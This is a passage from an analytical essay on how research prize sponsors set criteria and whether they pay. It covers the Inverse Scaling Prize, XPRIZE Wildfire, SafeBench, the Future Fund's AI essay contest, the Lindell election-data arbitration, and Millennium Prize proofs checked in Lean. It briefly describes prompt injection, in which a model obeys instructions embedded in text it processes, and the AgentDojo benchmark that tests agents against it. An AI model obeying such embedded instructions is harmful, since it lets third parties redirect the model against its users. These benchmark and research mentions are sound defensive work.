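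The requirement to meet all six higher standards also made the grand prize's expected value very hard to estimate. Suppose a typical entry has a 50% chance of meeting each standard, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all six is then 1 in 64, and the chance that at least one of 99 entries does so is 79%. If the chance for each standard is 30%, the chance that anyone wins falls to about 7%. In practice, an entry that does well on one criterion probably does well on others, which makes a winner somewhat more likely. Entrants who slightly misjudged the reviewers' strictness would still greatly misjudge the expected value of the $100,000 prize.

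*Inverse Scaling Prize: Round 1 Winners* lists only third prizes, awarded before the original sponsor, the FTX Future Fund, dropped out between the final deadline and the final results. This is some evidence that the organizers didn't withhold larger prizes for lack of money. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, stepped in and gave $49,500. The 11 prizes were nominally worth $55,000, or 22% of the advertised sum, though people at the organizers' institutions could win the honor but not the money, and at least two winners had such an affiliation.

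### What later models did to the winning tests

Larger models soon did better on many of the winning tests. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM, a Google model whose largest version was bigger than any the contest had used. On seven of the 11 tests, performance fell as the model grew, then began to rise. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was almost perfect on the logic test.

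The recovery was incomplete. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the seven tests, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. GPT-4 did worse on the "heavy" quotations than every GPT-3 model. Wei and colleagues caution that the best model often performed close to chance.

These results mostly support the judges' caution. A $100,000 prize for the logic test would have rewarded a failure that disappeared from the leading model within months. But the judges could not have known which failures would last, and the rubric did not require entrants to predict this.

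Arguably the most important entry in the long run tested prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction contained in text it is supposed to process. It failed the measured requirement that results worsen at every step as models grow. The smallest models could not do the basic copying task, so results improved with size before they got worse. McKenzie and colleagues considered prompt injection a major security threat and thought it the kind of failure most likely to persist in larger models.

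### XPRIZE Wildfire's original targets

XPRIZE, a nonprofit that runs large prize contests, launched XPRIZE Wildfire in April 2023. XPRIZE told the press that the contest "will award $11 million prize funding" to teams that could detect and extinguish wildfires without human control.

XPRIZE Wildfire had two tracks. In the space-based track, a team had one minute to detect every fire across an area larger than some countries, then ten minutes to report the details with as few false alarms as possible. In the autonomous track, a team had ten minutes to find and put out a dangerous fire somewhere in 1,000 square kilometers, leaving decoy fires alone. The summer before the finals, XPRIZE (2025) wrote that the winner of each track "will receive $3.5M".

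According to XPRIZE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the rest of the purse consisted of $1.5 million per track for reaching milestones and a $1 million bonus for accurate, precise and rapid detection. The table compares this with the awards that XPRIZE announced in July 2025, January 2026 and September 2026.

| Part of the contest | Original purse | Earlier awards | September 2026 awards | Total |
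|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space-based track | $5 million | $300,000 | $1.05 million | $1.35 million |
| Autonomous track | $5 million | $750,000 | $2.5 million | $3.25 million |
| Detection bonus | $1 million | None | $1 million | $1 million |
| Whole contest | $11 million | $1.05 million | $4.55 million | $5.6 million |

### What the judges rewarded instead

On September 23, 2026, XPRIZE (2026) announced awards to five teams in the space-based track. SIRIUS Wildfire Alliance came first and won $500,000 for combining radar and optical data into a complete system. Team Snuffed won $250,000 for its method of weighing uncertain evidence. Three others received $100,000 each: MyRadar for commercial viability, DeepFire for a working alert system for spreading fires, and Mayday.AI for adapting an algorithm designed to detect volcanic ash.

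These achievements may be useful, but none of them is the one-minute detection that XPRIZE asked for. XPRIZE did not publish the teams' detection times in the announcement, but it said the results had revealed technical gaps that must be closed before satellites can reliably detect fires in real time.

The evidence is clearer in the autonomous track. Three teams competed in Alaska, but only two were among the five finalists XPRIZE had named. The other three finalists withdrew, including FireSwarm Solutions, which had raised investment and preferred to work on selling its product. Dryad Networks won $800,000 for second place. In *Dryad Wins International XPRIZE Wildfire Award for Autonomous Wildfire Detection and Suppression* (2026), the company reported detecting the fire in "12 minutes or less". The limit for both finding the fire and putting it out was ten minutes, so the company's own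 account supports the decision to withhold the $3.5 million.

The order of the smaller awards, however, depended on the judges' preferences rather than on speed. AURA Foresight detected its fire within ten minutes and came third, winning $500,000. The judges ranked Dryad higher because its system worked from detection to suppression without human help. That preference is sensible, since detection alone does not put out fires, but another panel could have chosen differently.

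Anduril Industries, a defense company, won $1.2 million for first place and the $1 million detection bonus. Mouallem, in *How to win an XPRIZE*, reports from the trials that Anduril failed to detect either of its first two test fires. The judges let it withdraw, demonstrate only its firefighting drones, or try again, and it chose to try again. XPRIZE credited Anduril's sensors with "rapid and precise" performance. Without the detection times, the bonus decision is much harder for outsiders to check than the main prize decision.

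### SafeBench paid its full purse

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran SafeBench, a judged contest with the same advertised total as the Inverse Scaling Prize, $250,000. The center asked for benchmarks (standard tests) that measure AI risks or help reduce them. The philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences paid for the contest. The *$250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement* listed three $50,000 prizes among the awards.

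The contest closed in February 2025 with nearly 100 submissions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported that the full $250,000 went to eight of them. One of the $50,000 prizes went to AgentDojo, according to Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025). AgentDojo tests AI agents under attacks that include prompt injection, the subject of an entry that won $5,000 in the earlier contest.

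SafeBench and the Inverse Scaling Prize are unusually comparable because each had a $250,000 prize pool and drew about 100 tests of AI models. SafeBench paid an average of about $2,500 per entry, and the Inverse Scaling Prize paid at most $556.

SafeBench's judges had to choose good benchmarks, whereas the Inverse Scaling Prize required evidence of a particular and rare kind of failure, so the difference does not show that SafeBench received better work. SafeBench also rewarded work that researchers might have done anyway, such as AgentDojo, which Invariant Labs and ETH Zurich had released the year before the award.

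### Two ways to read an unawarded prize

Withholding a top prize when no entry meets the standard can keep the award a reliable sign that the winner met it. If XPRIZE had paid $3.5 million to the best of three teams, fire services might have concluded that machines could already find and extinguish a wildfire in ten minutes.

The other reading is that the sponsor advertised a sum it was never likely to pay. XPRIZE Wildfire teams covered their own research and travel costs for three years. A team that expected the full $11 million to be awarded would have spent more than one that expected about half of it.

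How much an unawarded prize should worry contestants depends on what they expected. Suppose Mara, the invented entrant from the essay contest, thinks there is an 80% chance that a foundation has set a fair threshold for its top prize and a 20% chance that it has set an almost impossible one to attract publicity. She expects fair sponsors to pay the top prize 50% of the time and publicity seekers 5% of the time, so she puts the chance of payment at 41%. Then the foundation awards nothing, which she expects from a fair sponsor 50% of the time and from a publicity seeker 95% of the time. She is now 68% sure that the foundation is fair, and puts the chance of payment next time at 36%.

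That is a small loss of trust. But if she had expected fair sponsors to pay 90% of the time, her estimated chance of payment would have started at 73% and fallen to 30% after one unawarded prize. A sponsor that describes its target as a long shot therefore loses much less credibility by keeping the money than one that says it "will award" the prize.

### What smaller awards change

Smaller awards make an unawarded top prize easier to forgive, because contestants see that the sponsor spent money it could have kept. The Inverse Scaling Prize also made the winners of its smaller prizes co-authors of the organizers' paper, and it gave first-round entrants reviews and private test results so they could improve their work and enter again.

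But such awards weaken the incentive to reach the main target. An autonomous team sure of coming first would have earned $1.2 million without meeting XPRIZE's standard and $3.5 million by meeting it. If the team had foreseen the smaller award, it would have had only $2.3 million more to gain by meeting the standard.

They can also obscure the standard the sponsor was trying to protect. Dryad announced in a headline that it "wins" an XPRIZE Wildfire award, and its chief executive called the result "tremendous external validation" of its technology. A hurried customer might not notice that nobody had met the target.

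It also matters when sponsors announce their criteria. Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize knew from the start what each tier required, and they received about a fifth of the advertised money. XPRIZE paid out about half of its purse, but its published breakdown had no second or third places and no category such as commercial viability. Its judges had more freedom to be generous, but teams could not aim for awards they did not know about. A sponsor could combine the two approaches by announcing the smaller tiers in advance and guaranteeing part of the money to the best entries.

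ARC Prize states the result directly on its 2025 results page, with "The Grand Prize remains unclaimed" above the list of smaller awards. XPRIZE did not state outright in its announcement that nobody had won either $3.5 million prize. It came closest by quoting a Lockheed Martin vice president, who said that "the final prize remains on the horizon".

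## Sponsors that did not pay: the Future Fund and the Lindell election-data challenge

XPRIZE and the organizers of the Inverse Scaling Prize kept much of the money they had advertised but paid some contestants. The Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the crypto exchange FTX, paid nobody in its 2022 contest on the future of AI, because FTX went bankrupt before the deadline. A company owned by Michael Lindell, a Minnesota businessman and political activist, offered $5 million in 2021 to anyone who could show that its election data were not genuine. Its judges rejected the only claim, and the claimant was still trying to collect five years later.

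### Paying for a change of mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for essays that changed its beliefs about AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest, said the fund based its spending on very difficult judgments that few outsiders had examined. It might be worrying about a minor issue, worrying too little, or working on the wrong part of the problem. Discovering such a mistake could lead it to redirect hundreds of millions of dollars in grants.

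The fund published its probabilities for three statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that could transform the economy as much as cheap programs able to do any human job would. It also stated how far an essay had to move each probability to win.

| Statement | Fund's probability | Wins $500,000 | Wins $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, losing control of it will cause human extinction or something comparably bad | 15% | Moving it to 7% or to 35% | Moving it below 3% or above 75% |
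| People will develop AGI by January 1, 2043 | 20% | Moving it to 10% or to 45% | Moving it below 3% or above 75% |
| People will develop AGI by January 1, 2100 | 60% | Moving it to 30% | Not offered |

Like the Netflix Prize, these prizes offered payment if a number crossed a threshold. Other people could recompute a program's error on Netflix's ratings, but the Future Fund's 15% was Beckstead's personal opinion. An essay that moved him to 6% would have earned $500,000, but its author could not have proved that he had changed his mind, and the fund could have kept the money by reporting 8%.

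The fund described its probabilities as betting odds it considered fair. One can sometimes test such a claim by offering a bet, but a bet on AGI by 2043 would take 20 years to settle, and nobody could collect on a bet about extinction.

A fund that had changed its mind would want to change its grants too, and outsiders might notice. That gave it some reason to be honest, but the change in grants could take years to show. Outsiders also could not tell from the grants which essay had changed the fund's mind, or whether the fund had simply reacted to a new AI system released during the contest.

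### Superforecasters as a check on the sponsor

Beckstead acknowledged that contestants might doubt the fund's impartiality, since it had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI and might not want to admit a mistake. The fund therefore added a second panel, made up of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. The company Good Judgment would choose the panelists, who would decide independently.

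The superforecasters would read some of the entries that readers had voted for or nominated, and look for any that would have won if the superforecasters had been running the contest. An essay that shifted their probabilities far enough could win even if it did not persuade Beckstead. If they thought an entry deserved one of the prizes of $500,000 or more, the fund would pay at least $200,000, but to no more than one entrant for each of the three statements. For the smaller prizes, the fund would add the awards they recommended.

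They could add prizes but not take any away, which protected contestants if the fund was stingy or stubborn. They gave less protection to an unknown author whose essay attracted few votes. The fund also did not plan to read every entry, and relied partly on people it trusted to point out the good ones.

The fund also guaranteed at least $195,000 in prizes, with $50,000 for each of the three most informative essays and $15,000 for each of the next three to ten. It could award fewer of these prizes if somebody won a larger one. Contestants could check this guarantee by counting the awards, as they could in the AI Alignment Prize.

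The rest of the rules gave the fund broad freedom. Its decisions were final, it would not explain them to individual entrants, and entrants agreed that FTX's charitable arm would not be liable for any damages. The fund could change the rules freely for the first two weeks. From October 7 it could only clarify them where they were unclear or had "wacky unintended results". After the contest closed on December 23, it could change or discontinue the prizes. A contestant who started writing in mid-October could therefore expect the offer to stay the same until the deadline.

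### The bankruptcy and what contestants had spent

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and the fund's team announced its resignation the same day, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023). The contest had been open for seven weeks and had six left to run. Beckstead added a personal note at the top of the announcement, saying that contestants now seemed very unlikely to receive any prizes.

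Only work published after the announcement could win, so contestants could not submit old essays. One had spent a couple of weeks studying arguments about AI risk and had set aside five more for research and writing. Another had put a good deal of time into a draft. Some people argued that contestants like these had a stronger claim to help than researchers who had lost a grant before starting their project, because the contestants had already put in work. But most of them would have won nothing even if FTX had survived, so each had lost only a chance at a prize.

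The collapse also affected other contests. The Inverse Scaling Prize lost its sponsor, as described earlier. Metaculus, a forecasting website running a tournament with a Future Fund grant, promised that the winners would still get their prizes. In December an entrant in Autocast, a contest for AI systems that forecast events, asked whether FTX money funded the awards (hrosspet, 2022, *Source of funding*). The reply was that the organizers were still waiting for a funding decision from Open Philanthropy.

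Even money FTX had already paid out was in doubt. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) said the center had received $1.25 million and would set it aside to return, because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report describes other researchers trying to repay grants before anyone could order them to.

### Open Philanthropy's replacement

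Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, soon announced it would run a contest on the same questions in 2023. Open Philanthropy (2022) described it as a new contest rather than a continuation, with less money, different judges and a different way of choosing winners. Work published since September 23, 2022 was eligible, so people who had started essays for the Future Fund could still use them.

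The new rules covered two of the Future Fund's three statements, those on AGI arriving by 2043 and on the danger of losing control of it, but Open Philanthropy (2023) dropped the numerical thresholds. A panel of its employees would rank the essays, giving 67% of the weight to how much an essay changed a judge's beliefs and 33% to how well it clarified the concepts involved. An essay could count as changing a judge's beliefs without altering the judge's main estimate, for example by making very early or very late dates seem more likely.

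The six best essays would share $225,000, with two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. A ranked contest with a fixed total had replaced the threshold prize. Judges who secretly changed their minds could no longer save their employer money by denying it, which is the advantage Malcomson identified in paying by rank. The total was slightly larger than the $195,000 the Future Fund had guaranteed. Contestants who had counted on the guaranteed prizes lost little, provided they trusted the new panel, but those who had hoped for $1.5 million lost most of what had attracted them.

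Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that entrants would not write for one person's beliefs, but it published the range of the panel's opinions. The judges' probabilities of AGI by 2043 ran from about 10% to 45%, and their probabilities of catastrophe, if AGI came by 2070, from about 5% to 50%. An argument that surprised one judge might therefore be familiar to another. Judging took three rounds. A first group read the entries blind, solely to remove those not made in good faith. The judges then chose at least 24 finalists, and from those the six winners.

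*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that the contest drew 135 entries, which works out to about $1,670 in prize money per entry. One first prize went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who disputed an argument from human evolution that AI systems' abilities might suddenly advance beyond their alignment. Other winning titles included "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default" and "Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe". Open Philanthropy had spent heavily on AI risk, yet it paid people who argued that the risk was smaller than it thought, which is some evidence against the fear that led the Future Fund to hire superforecasters.

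Schukraft warned readers against taking the results too seriously. The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. They could easily imagine a different panel reasonably choosing other winners. This fits the evidence on how often researchers disagree about proposals, and an honest sponsor loses little by admitting it after paying the prizes.

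Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for work that nobody had entered. The institute had run a tournament in which participants forecast risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Schukraft called its results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI, which was what the contest had sought. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, mostly before the Future Fund announced its contest, so neither contest can have prompted it. The payment came on top of the $225,000, so it took nothing from the entrants, but it was larger than either first prize. The institute also had other ties to Open Philanthropy, which had recommended $6.3 million in grants for its later research.

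### The $5 million election-data challenge

In August 2021 Lindell held a "Cyber Symposium" in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. He believed he had data, captured from the internet during the 2020 US election, that proved Chinese interference. To get people to take the claim seriously, his company, Lindell Management, advertised a "Prove Mike Wrong Challenge" that offered $5 million for proof that the data were "not valid data from the November Election".

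The official rules set contestants the harder task of proving that the data "unequivocally does NOT reflect information related to the November 2020 election". Three judges chosen by the company would decide, in their professional opinion, whether an entry had proved this "to a 100% degree of certainty".

The American Arbitration Association's *Reasoned Decision and Final Award* (2023) reports that Lindell Management had its own group of software professionals look at the data before the symposium. They had expected packet captures, which are recordings of the small packets in which computers send data over the internet. These recordings include each packet's time and its sender's and recipient's addresses, which an expert can check for tampering. None of the group could find packets in the files, and one member testified that he had advised Lindell to call the contest off.

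Robert Zeidman, a software developer with 45 years of experience, entered without much hope of winning. He told friends that Lindell would not offer $5 million unless experts had already checked the data. Entry was free, and he received the rules to sign only after he traveled to Sioux Falls.

Over two days, the company gave Zeidman 11 files:

- a silent video of somebody working with software
- a diagram of voting machines and their network connections
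- four encoded text files, one of which was a list of internet addresses
- a large spreadsheet
- a summary
- three very large files of ones and zeros that he could not open.

One of the judges later testified that organizers had applied a simple cipher to at least one file to "separate the men from the boys". Zeidman submitted a 15-page report arguing that the files contained no packets and nothing related to the election. He was the only participant to claim the prize, according to ABA Journal's *MyPillow founder must pay man $5M in 'Prove Mike Wrong' challenge*.

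Two of the three judges had technical backgrounds, and one of them was an expert whose advice Lindell relied on. The third was Lindell Management's lawyer, who said he had written the rules. The judges decided that Zeidman had not won. The two technical judges testified that they had considered his report seriously, but one wrote up his reasons only after the decision, and the lawyer received the other's notes, which were then edited for submission.

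The question in this contest was factual rather than a matter of quality, and people can often establish where a computer file came from. But the sponsor wrote a vague test, demanded certainty, and chose its own adviser and its own lawyer to apply the test, so Zeidman was no better placed than an essayist whose work the judges disliked.

### What the arbitrators decided

The rules sent all disputes to private arbitration instead of court. Three arbitrators heard Zeidman's claim in Minneapolis in January 2023. Both sides agreed that the arbitrators should decide for themselves whether he had won. This helped Zeidman greatly, because he had to show only that the contest judges were wrong, not that they had acted improperly.

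The arbitrators first had to decide what the criterion meant. Lindell Management used the dictionary definition of "related to", which is "connected to" or "about". On that reading, a file that mentioned a candidate or a polling place was enough to defeat a claim. The arbitrators replied that a news article about the election would then count as election data, and the contest "would not really be a contest at all". They noted that the rules also referred to information "from" the election and to "election data", and concluded that the data had to come from the election process itself.

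They then reasoned that a file without packets was not from the election, and so could not be related to it. Lindell had said he would provide data captured from the internet, and everyone agreed that such data come in packets.

This made the files easy to assess. The spreadsheet was the hardest for Zeidman because it had column headings with dates around the election, cities, internet addresses and the names Trump and Biden. But it was only a summary, full of inconsistencies, to which somebody had added headings and other information. It did not count because it contained no packets.

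It was also hard to prove what the three unopened files did not contain, because they were unreadable. Lindell Management argued that Zeidman should have used a program shown in the silent video. The arbitrators replied that the contest files did not include the program. They added that, according to a contest judge, it would only have produced another spreadsheet like the one they had rejected.

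In April 2023 the arbitrators unanimously ordered Lindell Management to pay Zeidman $5 million within 30 days. They did not decide whether China had interfered in the election or whether, as Zeidman had also alleged, the company had created the contest knowing that it would never declare a winner.

### Why the courts disagreed

Courts rarely overturn arbitrators, because they generally have to confirm an award if the arbitrators were even arguably interpreting the contract, however badly they did it. Judge John Tunheim confirmed the award on that ground in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Confirming Arbitration Award* (2024). He agreed with the arbitrators that the data had to come from the election process, but he found it "quite a leap" to conclude that only packet captures could qualify, and thought they had probably relied on evidence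 from outside the contract. He sympathized with them for having to interpret a poorly written contract, and said he might have reached a different result himself.

In July 2025 a federal appeals court reversed the lower court's ruling. Loken (2025), in *Robert Zeidman v. Lindell Management LLC*, wrote for three judges that the arbitrators had exceeded their powers. Under Minnesota law, which governed the contest, a clearly worded contract must be interpreted by its wording alone. The arbitrators stated this principle and said the rules were clear, but then used Lindell's publicity and the expectations of his experts to add a requirement for packet captures, which the rules never mentioned. The court held that neither arbitrators nor judges may change terms the parties have agreed to, even if those terms are unfair.

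The two courts therefore agreed that the packet requirement was doubtful but disagreed about whether the arbitrators' mistake was bad enough to undo the award. The answer may depend on where a case is heard. According to the law firm Fredrikson, several US appeals courts will set aside an award if the arbitrators knowingly ignored the law, while three others reject that ground entirely and would probably have let Zeidman keep his award.

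Zeidman could have argued that the rules were ambiguous, which would have let the arbitrators consider Lindell's advertisements and interviews. But the rules gave Lindell Management "sole discretion" to resolve any ambiguity. Zeidman avoided that clause by agreeing that the wording was clear, but he could then no longer use the evidence that best supported him.

The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in January 2026. In February he asked for a rehearing by the same arbitrators. Lindell Management replied that this would be "futile" because his proof rested entirely on the absence of packets (Law&Crime, *'Prove Mike Wrong' challenger still wants to be heard*). On August 12, exactly five years after the deadline for naming the winners, Tunheim canceled the award but sent the dispute back to the arbitrators (Transnational Dispute Management, *In Re Lindell Management LLC Litigation*,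 2026). He reasoned that they could interpret the rules in several reasonable ways without using outside evidence, and that these interpretations might lead to different results (Law&Crime, *Judge gives engineer one more shot to 'Prove Mike Wrong'*).

The table shows how the result depends on the meaning of a few words.

| What "related to the November 2020 election" means | Who took this view | What it means for the spreadsheet |
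|---|---|---|
| About the election in any way | Lindell Management | It names the candidates, so Zeidman loses |
| From the election process, and therefore in packets | The arbitrators | It has no packets, so it does not count |
| From the election process, in any format | Tunheim thought this a logical reading | Zeidman has to show that it was not genuine |

The appeals court rejected the requirement for packets but did not say that Zeidman had lost. On the third reading, he could still point to the spreadsheet's unknown source and its inconsistencies, though it is unclear whether those prove anything with 100% certainty.

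Lindell Management could easily have written a better rule, such as a promise of $5 million to anyone who showed that the files contained no packet captures recorded on election day. Contestants with the right software could have opened the files and checked. Lindell's description of his data suggested that test, and the company's experts could have applied it before the contest began.

### When a prize offer becomes a contract

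An offer of a reward for a lost dog becomes a contract when somebody finds the dog, because people can accept the offer by doing what it asks. A research prize can work the same way, but most contests also have rules that entrants agree to. The American Arbitration Association's arbitrators, following Minnesota cases, held that Lindell Management had a contract with Zeidman from the moment he entered. To win the arbitration, he had to prove that the contract existed, that he had met its conditions, and that the company had broken it.

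Under this approach, a sponsor has an obligation even to entrants who do not win, because it promised each of them a contest run by the rules. If the Future Fund had kept its money but refused to judge the essays, entrants could have argued that it had broken its promise to award at least six prizes. But each would have struggled to show that they would have won one. They had also agreed that FTX's charitable arm owed them no damages, and a bankrupt company rarely pays everyone it owes.

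Sponsors often reserve "sole discretion", but over different decisions. Lindell Management reserved the right to settle ambiguities in its rules. The Future Fund reserved the right to choose winners, as ARC did in its contest on latent knowledge and as the Clay Mathematics Institute does for its Millennium Prizes. Discretion over winners is harder to challenge, because a contestant who meets every published condition may still have no right to be paid.

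Neither kind lets a sponsor do whatever it likes. The arbitrators noted that a party with discretion under a contract must use it in good faith, which includes using it reasonably. They would therefore have rejected Lindell Management's reading of "related to" even if the company had been entitled to choose the meaning. But they made this point in a footnote, relying on a case about a pension plan, and did not need it for their decision. Their award has since been set aside for other reasons.

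Suppose Mara, the invented essayist, sues a foundation that kept its $50,000 under a clause giving it sole discretion. A court that applied the duty of good faith would ask whether the foundation had decided honestly and reasonably, not whether her essay was the best. The duty is therefore most useful against sponsors who leave evidence. Mara might win if emails showed that the foundation had decided to pay nobody before the essays arrived, or that the judges had not opened them. If the judges read her essay and called it unoriginal, she would almost certainly lose, even if they were wrong or were secretly trying to save money.

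A sponsor can also weaken its duty of good faith by stating in advance what it will not do. The Future Fund's rules warned that it would skip entries and refuse to explain rejections, so a contestant could hardly call either one bad faith.

Even a strong case may not be worth bringing, because a contestant who wins may still have to pay their own lawyers. Zeidman's arbitrators ordered no payment toward his legal fees because the contest rules did not provide for it. Years of litigation can be worthwhile for $5 million, but not for a typical essay prize. Zeidman also had better legal remedies than many contestants. The rules let his arbitrators award whatever a court could, whereas a cheated winner of the Netflix Prize could have recovered only out-of-pocket costs.

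### What escrow, insurance and trustees would have prevented

Contestants have to worry that a sponsor will be unable to pay or will refuse to. In the earlier example of a $30,000 prize, all five researchers enter only if they think a deserving entry has at least a two-thirds chance of being paid. If they think the sponsor has a 90% chance of still having the money, and a 70% chance of paying fairly if it does, the combined chance is 63% and some of them stay out. Removing the risk of bankruptcy raises the chance to 70%, and they all enter. If the sponsor instead appoints judges who the researchers think have a 90% chance of deciding fairly, the combined chance rises to 81%.

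The simplest protection against bankruptcy is escrow, in which the sponsor hands the prize money to an independent agent, who releases it under agreed conditions. Prepayment to the design site worked much the same way. If the Future Fund had put $195,000 in escrow when it opened the contest, the agent would still have had the money in November, and someone else could have judged the entries. The sponsor loses the use of its money in the meantime, which at 4% interest would cost $200,000 a year on Lindell's $5 million.

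Escrow may fail if the money did not properly belong to the sponsor. Prosecutors accused FTX's founder of stealing billions of dollars from customers, and the researchers who tried to return their grants feared somebody would demand the money. An escrow agent holding FTX's prize money could have faced the same demand, so contestants need to know the source of the money as well as who holds it.

Escrow does little to stop a sponsor from refusing to pay, because the agent pays whoever the judges name. If the $5 million had been in escrow, Lindell Management's judges could still have rejected Zeidman, and the agent would have returned the money to the company. Sending unclaimed money to a charity would mean the sponsor saved nothing by refusing, but it may have other reasons to refuse. Paying Zeidman would have meant admitting that the data Lindell had promoted for months were not what he said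 they were. Escrow would still have helped Zeidman after a final award in his favor, since he would not have had to worry about whether the company could pay.

A sponsor can also buy insurance against somebody winning. If a $500,000 prize has a 4% chance of being won, the insurer expects to pay $20,000 and might charge $30,000. The sponsor then needs only the premium, and the prize can still be paid if the sponsor later goes bankrupt, as long as the policy stays in force. Unlike money in escrow, most of the prize money is out of reach of the sponsor's creditors, because the insurer supplies it.

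Insuring a prize shifts the financial reason to reject a good entry from the sponsor to the insurer. The sponsor may then be too generous, so the insurer will want a test that the sponsor cannot influence, such as whether a spacecraft reaches a certain altitude. An insurer could not sensibly cover a prize that depends on whether Beckstead changes his mind. If Lindell's vaguely worded prize had been insured, another party would have had millions of dollars at stake in how an arbitrator read "related to".

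A third-party trustee can appoint the judges as well as hold the money, so that the judges have no reason to save the sponsor's money and no reputation to protect in the dispute. Neutral experts would still have had to interpret the rules of Lindell's challenge, but Zeidman would at least have had a hearing from people who had not written those rules or advised Lindell. In the Corrigibility Research Fund, Lightcone holds the donor's money but Harms chooses the winners. Having Lightcone hold the money makes the donor less likely to back out, but it does not protect researchers from Harms's mistakes.

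| Arrangement | If the sponsor goes bankrupt | If the sponsor wants to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow, with unclaimed money returned to the sponsor | Protects contestants unless creditors can reclaim the money | No protection |
| Escrow, with unclaimed money sent to a charity | The same | Removes the financial reason to refuse, but no other |
| Insurance | Protects contestants if the insurer can check the result | The insurer may refuse instead |
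| Trustee who holds the money and appoints the judges | The same as escrow | Protects contestants if the judges can apply the criterion |
| Outside judges only | No protection | Protects contestants if the judges can apply the criterion |

The Future Fund's superforecasters belong in the last row. The fund had done more than most sponsors to address the fear that it would refuse to pay, but nothing visible about the risk that it would be unable to. If it had given a trustee both the money and the choice of judges, the contest could have continued without it. The trustee would have needed a new criterion, though, because only Beckstead could report whether an essay had changed his mind. The judges would have had to say whether it had changed theirs.

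## The Millennium Prizes after machine-checked proofs

Lindell's challenge ended in a dispute over the meaning of a few words. The Millennium Prizes are for problems that mathematicians have stated precisely, and a computer can now check a proposed solution line by line. The sponsor still uses its own judgment to decide whether to pay.

That sponsor is the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offered $1 million in 2000 for the solution to each of seven famous problems. Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* quotes the mathematician Alain Connes as saying in 2000 that the problems were "totally inaccessible to computers". Between September and November 2026, AI systems and people working with them solved two of the problems, and computers checked the proofs within days. The institute has not paid anyone for either solution, and the present rules don't allow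 payment before late 2028.

### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. She first defines an even number as one that equals 2k for some whole number k. She then takes two even numbers, 2j and 2k, and claims that their sum is twice j + k. Lean confirms that 2j + 2k = 2(j + k), using a previously proved rule of arithmetic. If she had claimed that the sum was twice j × k, Lean would have rejected the proof. A small program called the kernel does the checking, so readers need to trust the kernel but not the author.

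People used to write the code for machine-checked proofs slowly by hand. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes software engineers who volunteered a few hours at the weekend to prove pieces of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity in September 2026 that mathematicians can now have AI write the code.

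A reader still has to check what a Lean theorem states and what it assumes. Lean accepts declared axioms without proof, so anyone could declare a famous conjecture as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. An author could also give the conjecture's name to an easier statement.

Both dangers mattered on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function closely connected to the distribution of the primes. The function equals zero at every negative even number, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers with a real part of 1/2. Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines long. A referee reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it.

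Alpöge could not have substituted an easier statement for the Riemann hypothesis, because other people had already written the correct formal statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding it to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

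The kernel itself could still have been faulty, so the checkers also ran the proof through programs that other people had written in different languages. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these programs came with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were both correct. The organizations behind them, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed the statement.

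The proof's correctness is now verifiable in the economists' sense, because a court could hire anyone with a large enough computer to repeat the check. If the institute had promised $1 million for a Lean proof of Mathlib's statement, the prize would have been objectively scored, like Netflix's, and Alpöge would have won it within a day.

### What the Clay rules require

Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018), the Clay Mathematics Institute does not accept direct submissions. Instead, it follows the mathematical literature, where it expects any plausible solution to be "effectively unmissable". Once two years have passed since a qualifying journal published a solution, and mathematicians generally accept it, the institute decides whether it merits detailed consideration. If so, the institute appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area,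 and makes its decision after the committee reports.

The table lists the main conditions from Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, with the likely reason for each.

| Rule | What it protects against | What it costs a solver |
|---|---|---|
| A refereed journal of worldwide repute must publish the solution | Having to examine every amateur proof | The institute will not confirm in advance that a journal qualifies |
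| Two years must pass after publication | Paying for a proof with a hidden error | A long wait, during which the institute may change the rules |
| Mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution | A mistake by a few referees | The solver depends on strangers to study the work |
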